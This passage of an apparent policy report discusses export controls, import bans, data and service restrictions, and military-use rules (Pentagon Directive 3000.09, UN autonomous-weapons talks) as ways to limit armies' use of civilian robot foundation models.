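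Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre chip, scores 15,832, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. That is a real limit for a company training a frontier language model but a mild one for robotics. Training a policy the size of π0 on a trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² operations, which 700 H100s could do in about 20 hours at 40 percent efficiency. Fine-tuning takes far less computation.

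### Limits on Chinese robots in the United States

The United States has acted more directly against robot imports than exports. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves devices that use radio, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. Listed devices cannot receive new FCC authorisations. According to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* (2026), companies need an authorisation to import, market or sell such products, and the category includes humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous mobile robots.

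The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) gives the government's reasons: foreign agencies could use the data that robots collect to spy on Americans, or take control of the robots remotely, and the country could come to depend on foreign suppliers. These reasons concern the security of Americans who own the robots, and the notice does not rely on any finding that a foreign army uses them.

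The rule applies to robots from every foreign country, but it is "widely understood to target technology produced in China" (Morrison Foerster, *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, 2026). It could also affect American companies, because "foreign-produced" means anything that fails the Buy American test for a domestic product (LexBlog, 2026). That test generally requires American parts to make up more than 65 percent of the cost of components, with exceptions for some off-the-shelf goods. A humanoid assembled in Texas could therefore count as foreign if Chinese motors and sensors made up 40 percent of its component costs.

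The ban has large gaps. Models authorised before July 28 may be exempt (Pillsbury, 2026), so dealers could keep selling older robot dogs. The Pentagon can also approve individual foreign robots or whole classes of them. Foreign-produced drones have been on the Covered List since December 2025, with exceptions for toys and for models the Pentagon has cleared. The FCC has also proposed banning continued imports of some "military-grade" drones it had already authorised.

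Other measures restrict government purchases or could lead to tariffs. In June 2026, the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies. A 2023 law bars the Pentagon from signing contracts with listed companies and, from June 30, 2027, from buying their products through other suppliers. The listing does not ban imports. Congress has barred federal agencies from buying Chinese drones, and some members have proposed similar limits on ground robots. In September 2025, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, which would be a legal basis for tariffs.

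None of these measures prevents the PLA from buying a Chinese robot. They could reduce Unitree's foreign sales and leave it with less money for research, but they could also make it more dependent on Chinese customers, including universities that do defence work. They are more certain to leave the US military, which has sought Unitree robot dogs, with fewer suppliers.

### China's controls on drones and magnets

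China also restricts exports, and it has a ban on military use that US law lacks. In September 2023, it began requiring export licences for larger drones and for parts such as certain engines, thermal cameras and long-range radio links. A year later, it relaxed some limits on consumer drones but banned the export for military purposes of any civilian drone not on its control list.

In principle, this covers every cheap quadcopter bound for a front line, but it works only if the exporter knows the purpose, and a trader buying 500 drones for military use can say they are for agriculture. The restrictions on parts are probably more effective, because factories that build thousands of drones need regular deliveries of the same motor or camera, which are harder to disguise.

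The magnets in robot motors give China more leverage. Strong motors use magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron, often with a little dysprosium or terbium to keep them strong when hot. China makes about 90% of the world's supply of these magnets. In April 2025, it began requiring export licences for magnets containing dysprosium or terbium. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that month that the controls had affected the company's humanoid robot, Optimus, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used for military purposes.

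In October 2025, China announced much broader rules, which would have covered some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths and would generally have refused licences for foreign military users. It suspended them the next month, until November 10, 2026, as part of a trade truce with the United States. In return, the United States suspended a rule that extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set that suspension to end on November 9, 2026 unless the government extended it.

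A humanoid typically has a motor for each joint, so a shortage of the magnets in those motors could delay a whole fleet. Unlike model weights, magnets are also physical, hard to replace and easy to count. But export controls on magnets affect hospitals and warehouses as much as armies, unless officials can check where each shipment goes.

### Controlling weights, data or services

Governments could extend export controls to robot models. Timing is crucial because nobody can recall a model after its release, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. Khawam reaches a similar conclusion but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, meaning steps in the supply chain that only a few companies control. For robots, this would mean requiring a licence before a model is published, or controlling whatever users still have to get from someone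 else.

A control on weights would need a better criterion than compute, such as what the software does. BIS used that criterion in January 2020, when it restricted a type of software for training neural networks to find objects in satellite images. An entry for robots could likewise cover policies trained to track people or aim weapons. It would not cover π0, which is sensible if the aim is to control weapons, but an army would remain free to train π0 to do those tasks.

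Researchers object that licensing would damage open science. An article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access without doing much to reduce foreign risks. The damage would be especially great in robotics, because many small laboratories depend on shared data and models. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* adds that broad controls may push developers into countries with looser rules, where the US government would know less about where models go.

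Requiring a license to release model weights also raises a constitutional objection in the United States, where the government needs a very strong justification to require permission before someone speaks. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. Courts have treated some source code as speech because people read it and use it to exchange ideas. That argument is weaker for a model's three billion weights, which no one can read, but stronger for the paper and code published with them.

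The most serious objection to export controls is that foreign substitutes are available. If a US company may not publish a policy, an army can use a Chinese one. Qwen-VLA and the AgiBot World dataset are both Chinese, and a PLA laboratory would not need an American licence to use either. Another article in Just Security argues that shutting down open American models would not slow China and would lead other countries to adopt Chinese models. Companies with a stake in open models also oppose broad restrictions on them. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against such restrictions, according to Lawfare. As with technical safeguards, the objection is weaker if the controlled model is years ahead of its substitutes.

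Khlaaf and colleagues would shift attention from weights to data, arguing that AI systems consist of familiar hardware and software and are distinctive because of what they learn. They propose restricting data that supports military intelligence and targeting, and point out that the Munitions List may already cover some of it. For robots, this suggests controlling recordings of soldiers driving through craters or of robots handling shells, which few civilians need. Such data is also scarce, so controlling it could make a difference. But the armies that most want it can record their own, as the PLA's notice of June 2026 shows, and controls could not restrict the million recordings already online.

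Recovering a large model's full parameters from its outputs is much harder than training an imitation on them. The argument that limits on weights are futile because an attacker can copy a model by studying its answers is therefore only partly right. For a robot policy, though, an imitation trained on its recorded movements may be all that an army needs.

Their most ambitious proposal is to separate military AI from commercial models altogether. Their main concern is that commercial models learn from civilians' personal data, which could then help to find targets. Outsiders who tamper with a commercial model could also gain a way into military systems. Separation would have ruled out Scout AI's use of an open general model. It would also give customers less reason to fear that their household robot's recordings might train a weapon.

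Separation would put an army at a considerable disadvantage. The RT-X models owed most of their success with unfamiliar objects to web pretraining, and no army has enough data of its own to replace it. A military could pretrain its own backbone on public data with personal information removed, but it would pay much more for a model that was probably worse. It would also gain no protection from opponents who ignored the principle. Separation therefore makes more sense for protecting a government's own systems and citizens than for slowing the spread of military robots.

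Controls on services look more practical. A company that fine-tunes a model or runs it in the cloud knows its customer, keeps records and can stop providing the service. ITAR already covers such help when the robot is armed. The Commerce Department could extend its rule on support for military intelligence to all military users in embargoed countries, which would also cover fine-tuning for supply robots. This would not restrict published research. It also would not stop an army that can do the work itself. A front company could still pose as a farm or a mine, but the service provider would have a good chance of noticing from the recordings the company uploaded.

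### Rules on how armies use robots

Export law does not govern what a country's own army does with its own robots. In the United States, the main rule on such use is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and substantially revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

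Under the directive's 2023 text, senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Weapons that attack only targets chosen by an operator are exempt. A robot dog that aims at a person whom a soldier has selected would therefore need no senior review, even if a learned policy controlled its legs and aim. The same dog would need review if it chose the person itself. The directive does not cover supply robots, because they are not weapons.

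The directive also requires realistic testing, and new tests after a system changes, including through machine learning. This matters for foundation models because fine-tuning can alter behaviour that the new data doesn't cover. A unit that retrained its armed robots every week on recordings from the front would have to test them every week too. Commanders at war might find that hard to accept, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. The directive does not bind other countries' armies.

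International rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The conference's president, Julien Thoni, said the work should establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which are allowed but could be regulated.

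Most states wanted a legally binding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing. Their criticism describes the text fairly, since it does not say whether the instrument will be binding. However, the convention works by consensus, so the United States and Russia would have had to agree to a stronger mandate.

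A treaty on autonomous weapons would apply to how a robot is used, regardless of where its software came from. It could forbid a humanoid from choosing whom to shoot, whether its policy came from an arms company or from a laundry robot. It would probably not restrict supply, reconnaissance or mine clearance, the military jobs that civilian robot models suit best. Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance, because a robot that waits for a soldier's approval can look identical to one that does not, and the two may differ by a single setting.
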